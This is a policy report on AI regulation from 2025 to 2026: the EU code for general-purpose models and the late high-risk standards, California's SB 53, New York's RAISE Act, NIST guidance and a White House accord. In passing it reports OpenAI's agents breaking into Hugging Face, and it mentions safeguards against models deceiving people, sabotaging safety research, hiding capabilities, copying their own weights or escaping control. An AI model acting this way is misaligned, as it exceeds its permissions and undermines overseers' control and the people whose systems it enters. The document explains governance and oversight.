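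A company that signs and follows the code can use this to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55, but it does not gain a presumption of conformity. Only harmonised standards give that presumption, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains by comparing Article 55 with Article 40. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* wrongly states that signatories receive it. The code does contain a separate presumption that a company has met one of the code's measures if it divides up responsibility for risk in a set way, but this does not establish that the company complies with the law.

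In its guidelines, the Commission promises to concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, and it may reduce their fines to reflect the commitments they have carried out. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the duties in that chapter.

A company that does not sign must report to the AI Office how else it complies. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing the company's measures with those in the code, and it warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Although the code is not law, it is the de facto standard in dealings with the regulator, even for companies that rejected it, because the Commission has said it will use the code.

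Under Article 56 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission may give a code "general validity" across the EU through a binding act, but it still describes the general-purpose AI code as voluntary.

### Who signed

The European Commission's list of signatories to the Code fell from 28 in an early version to 21 in a later one, which includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Eight small organisations, among them Lawise and Virtuo Turing, are no longer listed, but no large developer has left. One organisation, AI Studio Delta, was added. The Commission does not give a reason for the departures on the page. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but some of the eight may never have been providers.

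xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign at all, as the trade publication PPC Land reported in July 2025, and objected that the code went beyond the Act. There is something to this, since Article 55 contains nothing about a company's "risk culture". On the other hand, a voluntary code may go further than the law, and Meta was free to comply differently. Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are missing from both lists.

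It is hard to tell what signatories changed in response to the code. On 31 July 2026, two days before fines became possible, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the code. A company could write such an account whether it had rebuilt its procedures or only relabelled them. The model reports would show which it had done, but they go to the AI Office and not to the public.

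The AI Office depends largely on what companies tell it. An open letter from three civil-society organisations, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), argues that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU should learn to verify them, for example by checking claims about compute and test results. By then the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information, on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

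### Guidance for the guidance

The code was meant to explain the Act, but it soon required guidance of its own. The Commission published FAQs on the code, and signatories set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply it consistently.

The taskforce discussed "marginal risk" clauses like the one in OpenAI's framework at its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. The code's rule on acceptable risk makes no exception for what competitors do, and companies had no official text on whether they could keep these clauses. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The AI Office gave this answer 16 days before fines became possible, and in a meeting of signatories, so Meta and other companies outside the code had to learn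 of it second-hand.

A longer explanation arrived on 28 October 2026 with the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It covers Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Most of the report is about Measure 8.1, which divides the work into four jobs:

- overseeing how the company manages risk
- owning the risk and managing it day to day
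- supporting and monitoring the people who own it
- checking independently that the system works

A company can be sure of meeting the measure if, as appropriate to its risks, it gives the first job to a board committee, the second to executives such as the head of research, the third to a senior executive with no responsibility for research or products, and the fourth to someone like a chief audit executive. It may use other arrangements that suit its structure, but then it can't be sure of meeting the measure. The report interprets the measure's wording and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist.

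The checklist appeared 475 days after the code, 452 days after the duty began and 87 days after the Commission could fine companies for breaching it. The duty-to-guidance interval for this measure is minus 23 days if the code was clear enough to act on, and 452 days if companies needed the checklist. The longer figure probably overstates the lag, because the code already described one arrangement that would satisfy the measure. The report containing the checklist is also framed as an answer to a research question, so it may not be the Commission's settled reading of the code. Governance was the last part to get a checklist, even though SaferAI had found it to be the area where most companies lagged furthest behind the best existing practice.

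The arrangements for outside evaluation are also unfinished. The code requires evaluators to have expertise in the risk, technical skill and good information security, but it does not name anyone to decide whether they meet these requirements. The Commission admitted in its 2025 guidelines that the market for evaluators was still developing and that their methods might be inconsistent at first. The AI Office later held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications.

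On 27 November 2026, the European Commission published a *Call for participants* inviting experts to another event, due in January 2027, on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The AI Office asks what these evaluators should be allowed to see, how much they may publish, when a company may redact their findings, and whether a regulator should grade them. It cites proposals by the AI Evaluator Forum, the research centre GovAI and the evaluator Apollo Research as possible models. The first drafts on this subject are coming from evaluators and researchers, who have their own interest in the outcome but are at least not the companies under evaluation.

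The answers may enter the code later, since the AI Office has promised to review it at least every two years. The European Commission says in its FAQ that it will invite signatories to sign each updated version. A company that finds a stricter version too demanding can therefore decline to sign, and the chairs will know this when they draft it.

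## Late standards and postponed duties for high-risk AI in the EU, 2025 to 2026

The EU published its code for general-purpose AI models 23 days before the duties it explains took effect. Companies that make high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, still lacked most of the promised technical detail in the summer of 2026, so legislators postponed the companies' duties.

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it serves one of eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, which include education, employment and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the laws in Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices. Providers of either kind of system must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and documentation, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level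 of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems.

### Waiting for the standards committee

The AI Act does not specify how accurate a high-risk system must be. Like other EU product laws since 1985, it leaves such details to European standards. The European Commission described the process for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write it, and the Commission reviews it. Systems that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the Act only after the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, this presumption can cover Articles 9 to 15, from risk management to cybersecurity, but only the parts that the standard deals with.

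CEN and CENELEC gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in June 2021. The Commission's first request, in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025. JTC 21 missed it, and the Commission issued a new request in June 2025. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives the new deadline as August 2025, while a presentation from the Council of the EU gives August 2026. The committee missed both dates. The presentation also projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so officials were planning for standards that might arrive after the duties they were meant to support had taken effect.

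JTC 21 had started drafting more than a year before the Act's final text appeared in July 2024, and it then had about nine months to match its drafts to the law. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reported that the committee had declined one shortcut, which was to develop two key standards jointly with the international standards bodies. The Commission ruled out another, ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, because its idea of risk and its overall objective differed from the Act's. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together.

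The Commission could have written common specifications itself. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure for approving standards. A draft normally goes through an enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties comment, and then a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the vote, and the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. This saves months, but a flaw that a consumer group reports during the enquiry may remain in the version that first takes legal effect.

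The table shows the main standards, based on a July 2026 list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, and on later notices.

| Subject | Standard | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026; in force as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
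| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In enquiry since 7 May 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

Marcelin's briefing, updated on 21 October, still listed only one finished standard and reported that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

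The finished standard, EN 18286, gives a rough idea of how long the others may take. It entered enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October, 349 days after the enquiry opened. At that speed, the cybersecurity standard would take effect in late April 2027, and any draft that enters enquiry after 18 December 2026 would miss even the postponed start of the duties. One case is a thin basis for a forecast, and the committee can beat predictions, since the catalogue had expected EN 18286 in January 2027. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* now forecasts publication of the cybersecurity standard in that same month.

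### Who writes the standards

Research on private standard-setting suggests that whoever does the drafting during a delay gains influence, so it matters who sits on JTC 21, but outsiders cannot find this out in any detail. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it holds no record of members' employers, and the committee's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert. About 200 people registered for the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

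The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission responded with results from a March 2025 questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This seems to conflict with *Regulating AI Agents*, which describes a committee drawn largely from industry. The questionnaire is weak evidence either way. Its results are on a platform that requires a login, and "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, which is why the group asked in its complaint for consultants to name their clients.

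Some public-interest groups have substantial roles in writing the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year in EU grants for all its standards work, including AI. The Commission concedes that such groups struggle with the length and cost of the process.

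None of this shows who shaped the text. Showing that would require tracing a clause from one participant's comment to the final standard, and the comments and minutes are confidential. The Commission argues that it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The one decision that outsiders can follow counts mildly against the idea that industry gets what it wants. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough, although companies already certified under it would have gained most if it had been. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that industry involvement could dilute the Act's limits on agents, but nobody outside the committee can currently check this risk.

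### The classification guidelines

A company needs these standards only if its system is high-risk. The Commission had to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, six months before the duties were due to start. A week before the deadline, Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told members of the European Parliament that amending the Act would allow "a bit more time to work on either guidelines or specification or standards" (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

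The Commission missed the date, then confirmed a further delay while it worked through stakeholder feedback. CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* (2026) describes this as the second missed deadline. A draft appeared on 19 May, with comments open until 23 June. Duball noted that it was unclear at that point when the Commission would finish the text or whether it would consult again.

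The draft was 106 days late. This report does not count drafts as guidance, and the final version could not appear before the consultation closed, 141 days after the deadline. The draft also explains only who is covered. The Commission will explain the duties themselves later, in separate guidelines, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026).

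### A boiler that saves gas

*EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, gives an example of the guidance companies had been waiting for. It discusses software that tunes the flame in a household gas appliance to burn less fuel. The maker describes the software as an efficiency feature.

Under the Act, a component is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. The software's purpose is to save fuel, so it does not perform a safety function, but a faulty setting could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. The Commission therefore classifies it as a safety component, whatever the maker calls it. Most smart-home devices are not safety components because their failure would only leave a room cold or raise a bill.

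The second test had been in the Act since 2024, so a careful lawyer would have seen the danger. But no lawyer could tell the maker whether the Commission would treat the stated purpose as decisive. It was also unclear whether a product would still be high-risk if its manufacturer followed harmonised standards and checked it without an outside assessor. Some companies had hoped it would not be, but the Commission rejected that reading for toys and machinery.

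The law changed sixty-nine days after the draft came out. Under the amended Article 6, AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation is not a safety component. However, the next paragraph still counts any system whose failure would endanger health and safety as one, so the boiler software's classification does not change.

If a company presents a general-purpose chatbot as suitable for almost anything, and high-risk uses are foreseeable, the Commission treats those uses as part of the product's purpose. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough to prevent this if the marketing suggests otherwise. Splitting the system into separate modules or agents does not prevent it either, because the Commission will assess them together.

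The draft reads the high-risk category narrowly for products and broadly for general-purpose software. Hogan Lovells, writing about chatbots, calls the broad reading "a very significant expansion" of the rules, while William Fry, with household appliances in mind, praises the Commission for resisting pressure to read the category broadly. A company selling an office assistant could hardly have predicted the draft's treatment of general-purpose software from the statute.

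In the employment examples, software that assigns shifts based on availability and distance is not high-risk, but software that assigns them based on a worker's punctuality can be.

### How the law moved

More than 110 EU-based businesses had asked for a two-year pause, largely because the guidance and standards were missing. The Commission proposed its amendments in November 2025. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. It delayed the Annex III duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the Annex I duties by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

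In the recitals, legislators blamed the postponement on the late arrival of standards, common specifications and "alternative guidance", and on the slow creation of national authorities. Gao Ya (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point for supervision, a step due in August 2025. Even if JTC 21 had finished the standards on time, many countries would still have had nobody ready to enforce the rules.

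The postponement improved the measured lag, although the Commission did not write the guidelines any faster. The draft guidelines came 75 days before the Annex III duties on the old timetable and 562 days before them on the new one. The legislators exempted one provision from the postponement, Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to issue the classification guidelines.

The European Union also set new deadlines for the Commission. Guidelines on how the Act fits with existing product laws are due by 1 August 2027. Guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, 91 days before the Annex III duties start. It will include a voluntary template, which was originally meant to be binding. Legislators said that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but they put this in a recital, which creates no duty. The start dates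 no longer depend on whether the measures are ready.

The Commission is early with one piece of guidance, the template for the fundamental rights impact assessment that certain users of high-risk systems must complete before using them. It published a draft in November 2026. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk, and companies could volunteer to try the template. The duty takes effect most of a year after the consultation closes.

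### Was the delay fair?

The argument for postponement is that nobody should be fined for failing a test the authorities are still writing. It is strongest for companies that could not tell whether the Act covered them, like the boiler maker, but also strong for manufacturers that normally certify their own products. Under the amended Article 43, they may keep doing so for a product containing high-risk AI only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the high-risk requirements. Until JTC 21 finishes the standards, they cannot do this and would have to use outside assessors, whose competence in AI is still developing. William Fry considers the Commission's case for the delay "defensible on its own terms".

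The argument is much weaker for other duties. A company doesn't need a European standard to start keeping logs, documenting its training data or deciding which employee can override the system. William Fry warns that this work takes months and that the substance of the duties has barely changed, so a company that begins in 2027 may not finish in time. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money early and gained little, which gives companies less reason to prepare early for the next deadline.

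The delay also lasts longer for some people than the dates suggest. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. The European Union has clarified that selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could first sell a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those for private employers have no such deadline. Data protection and discrimination law would still cover job applicants, but they would lack the documentation that makes a discrimination claim against software easier to prove.

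Many AI products change often enough to lose this protection, but the rule gives companies a reason to describe a change as minor.

Legislators could have let the duties begin and delayed only the fines, as they did for general-purpose models and as South Korea did for its whole Act. Authorities would then have started learning from real documentation before penalties applied. But unlike South Korea, many member states had no authority in place to do this, which explains the postponement better than the missing standards do.

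### How ready were companies?

The public case for the delay includes little evidence about how prepared companies were. Legislators blamed late standards and slow national preparations for a compliance burden "heavier than expected", but the recitals contain no survey figures, not even the share of providers that had started work. The 110 businesses that asked for a pause were self-selected, and a company can want more time whether or not it has prepared. The Korean start-up survey described earlier did cover preparation, but start-ups in another country are a poor stand-in for European manufacturers.

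The AI literacy rules suggest that such complaints can change what a duty requires as well as its date. Since February 2025, the Act had required companies to ensure that staff working with AI understood it sufficiently. Under the new text, companies need only "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, with no particular level required. The new text's recitals cite stakeholders' experience and unspecified "data" on the burden for smaller companies.

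### The labelling code

The Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code for Article 50 were both available when its duties began on 2 August 2026. The article requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect, and organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them. The Commission began work on the code in late 2025, as ETUC reported that December. By comparison, JTC 21 took 38 months from the first request to its first published standard.

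By mid-August more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed the labelling code, according to Gao. The code for general-purpose models has 21 signatories, but far fewer companies make such models.

Marking AI-generated content was an easier subject because companies already had ways to do it. OpenAI uses two of them, Content Credentials, which attach a record of a file's origin, and SynthID, a hidden watermark. Nobody has an equally settled way to decide whether a hiring system is fair enough. Codes also don't need national votes or publication in the Official Journal, but following one doesn't create a presumption of compliance. The European Union cited that limited effect when it removed the Commission's power to approve codes through binding acts, including its power to give the code for general-purpose models general validity.

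Even with the code in place, legislators gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Organisations that publish deepfakes got no extension and had to disclose them from 2 August.

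## United States: company documents given legal or official force, 2025 to 2026

California avoided Europe's long wait for technical standards by making companies write the details themselves. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect 94 days later, on 1 January 2026.

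Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models. He set up a working group instead, and its report became the basis of SB 53, according to Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Legislators removed a requirement for independent safety audits before passing SB 53.

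In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators describe published frameworks as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already established voluntarily. They add that not all developers report enough. The legislators thus acknowledge in the statute that the idea came from the companies, whereas outsiders have to compare drafts of the EU code and guess whether officials copied the companies.

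### What SB 53 requires

The law covers "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The threshold is ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

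A large developer's framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. Legislators chose the subjects but let each company decide how to address them. For example, they set no minimum number of tests, and a company that rarely used outside assessors could arguably comply by saying so.

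Legislators settled how much harm counts as catastrophic, which companies had disagreed about. They defined a catastrophic risk as one that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The casualty figure is lower than OpenAI's or xAI's. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The risk need only be "foreseeable and material", and legislators, like the companies, did not say how likely a disaster must be before a company has to stop.

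Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Companies can meet this requirement with the "system cards" they already publish with their models. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

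Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights, for instance, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the EU code requires a report within five days if a model copies out its own weights. The narrow definition became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the public will see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

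A large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to provide a required document or report, or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish model reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

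### Nobody to write the guidance

The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who is covered, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It sends recommendations to the legislature, which would have to amend the law for them to take effect. The department is not required to review the ten subjects in the same way, and no state body is responsible for explaining what makes a threshold good or a safeguard adequate.

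California's duty-to-guidance interval therefore has a start date but no end date. An official text could still come from the Office of Emergency Services, which may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated text counts as complying with the state's reporting duty, but breaks state law if it then fails to follow that text. Federal guidance that is not binding under federal law could thus become enforceable under California law, though only for incident reports.

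When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, she objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She and the legislature responded mostly by copying California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Companies can therefore write one text instead of two, but the change does little to address the lack of specificity, since the companies still supply the specifics.

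Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table shows the main differences.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines that it happened or has good reason to believe so |
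| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule agreed with the regulator |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years |
| Power to write detailed rules | Only to recognise federal reporting standards | Broad |

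The last row matters most for guidance lag. New York gave rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which has regulated banks' and insurers' cybersecurity for almost a decade. The office may add reporting or publication requirements, including on what companies disclose after an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers fund the office in proportion to their share. By mid-November the office had opened registration, and the state's attorney general, Letitia James, had announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

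The California and New York laws may not last long. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine considers these two possible prime targets. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### The first dispute: GPT-5.3-Codex

The first accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, one level below the "Critical" rating that GPT-6 Astra later received. It was the first OpenAI model to reach High in that category. The framework required special safeguards for such models, to protect against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that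 OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had explained in the safety report published with the model that the extra safeguards are needed only when a model has high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

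The dispute therefore has two parts, the wording of the documents and the abilities of the model, and OpenAI's reply needs to be right on both. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. It is hard to be sure about the wording without knowing what OpenAI's staff understood the clause to mean when they wrote it. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI cannot prove GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's position is weaker on this point than on the wording, because a company without a reliable test for an ability should be slow to conclude that the ability is absent.

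The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July break-in. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 forbids. But the older, general laws are more useful to the state than a claim that a company misread its own document, because they let it ask a court to stop the conduct itself.

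### How a vague promise becomes a vague law

If the attorney general had sued over GPT-5.3-Codex, the court would first have had to decide what OpenAI's framework required. SB 53 would have been little help, because on that point it only requires the company to comply with its framework. A judge interpreting an ordinary regulation could look at what the agency was trying to achieve, or at guidance it had issued. In this case, OpenAI wrote the rule and would also have been the defendant. It knows better than anyone what it meant, but it would have had the most to gain from a narrow reading.

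When a contract clause is unclear, courts sometimes read it against the party that drafted it. Legislators could have adopted a similar presumption for safety frameworks. They did tell courts to interpret the act liberally, but it is not clear that this instruction extends to a company's own text.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the law has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's honest belief in its own reading might reduce the penalty, which depends on severity, but would not be a defence.

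The law also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises. Before 2026, a company that broke a precise promise risked little beyond embarrassment. Now a company that writes "we will notify the authorities immediately" can be penalised if it doesn't, whereas one that writes "we may notify the authorities" almost certainly can't. The law therefore penalises companies for breaking the kind of firm commitment that SaferAI's scoring rewarded. This is a prediction about incentives, and the clearest example of softened wording, xAI's, dates from August 2025, before Newsom had signed the bill. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for a company of OpenAI's size, which may weaken both the pressure to keep promises and the incentive to soften them.

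Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the legal minimum as basically to adopt a safety plan of one's choice and be honest about it. He meant that OpenAI should be embarrassed, but his description is also a fair account of what the law can achieve. Because OpenAI had to publish both its framework and its report on the model, an outside group could compare the two within days and force the company to state its interpretation publicly. OpenAI will now find it harder to choose a different interpretation for its next model. The dispute partly served as guidance, though the interpretation came from OpenAI itself.

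### Changing the text

A company can also change its framework. OpenAI explained the disputed clause in the report on the model, not in the framework. If the explanation only clarified the text, it created no further duty. If it was a "material modification", OpenAI had 30 days to publish the changed framework with a justification, but legislators did not define "material".

Anthropic made a much larger change that month by dropping its promise to pause on its own if safeguards were not ready. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be no safer. It also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that some of the strongest protections in the old policy, such as security against the best-resourced state hackers, were probably out of reach for a company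 acting alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk.

These are serious reasons, and GovAI, as described earlier, preferred the candour to a promise the company would not keep. But a promise to pause matters only when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, which is usually when competitors are close behind. If competitors' progress is a reason not to pause, the commitment is weakest when people would most want to rely on it.

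The change may not have affected the text that California enforces. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its scaling policy as a voluntary document. A company can therefore make more ambitious commitments in its voluntary policy than in its compliance framework. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers both documents, but the company is only required to follow the framework it publishes under the law.

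Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publicly justify any material change. New York has the same rules. Neither state requires a company to give notice of a change, get approval for it, or keep its protections at least as strong as before. Nobody assesses whether the justification is sound. In principle, a company whose next model would breach its framework could weaken the framework the day before release and explain the change within the month. It would break the law only if it released the model before changing the framework or misled people about what it had done.

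A rule against weakening safety frameworks would probably backfire. Developers that could never retreat from a commitment would make as few as possible, and the rule would have most hurt the most cautious companies of 2023, which wrote their commitments early, when nobody knew which tests would work. Requiring advance notice would have fewer drawbacks. If companies had to publish a weakened framework 30 days before relying on it, instead of up to 30 days after changing it, critics could object while the decision was still open. New York's regulator might be able to require this under its power to add publication requirements, but California would need to amend its law.

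### Federal guidance that nobody has to follow

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes the nearest thing the United States has to official guidance on AI risk. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, has four functions: govern (name the people responsible), map (work out where a system could do harm), measure (assess those risks) and manage (deal with the most serious). NIST wrote it for any organisation that builds or uses AI, including hospitals and banks, so it contains no capability thresholds or pass marks.

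NIST's later guidance was more relevant to developers of the most capable models. The agency added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, and between then and January 2025 it circulated two drafts on managing the risk of misuse of the most capable models. The Trump administration redirected this work in its July 2025 plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework, and gave NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a larger role in evaluating models for national-security risks.

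In January 2026 the centre released a draft on good practice for automated benchmark tests of language models and asked the public for information about securing AI agents. The following month it announced an initiative on standards for agents. The benchmark draft would help companies report their scores in a form that others can check. But neither the draft nor the request for information is final guidance, and a good test method does not tell a company what result should stop a release. California requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "national standards" into their frameworks, so whatever NIST finishes will matter under state law.

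President Trump added a second voluntary mechanism on 2 June 2026 with an executive order that created a pre-release review for what it calls covered frontier models. The order came 17 months after he revoked President Biden's order on AI, as PPC Land (2026) reported. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both called the review an important step, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". Because companies may decline the review, their praise is weak evidence of what they would accept as a requirement.

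### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House has since listed as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page text with four layers of control:

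- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not break into other systems or use them in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

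The accord divides responsibility for risk much as the EU code does, except that under the code the independent check can come from inside the company. The accord differs more from the companies' own frameworks because it contains no capability thresholds and no promise to hold a model back. It covers how well a company checks its controls, but not which controls the company needs.

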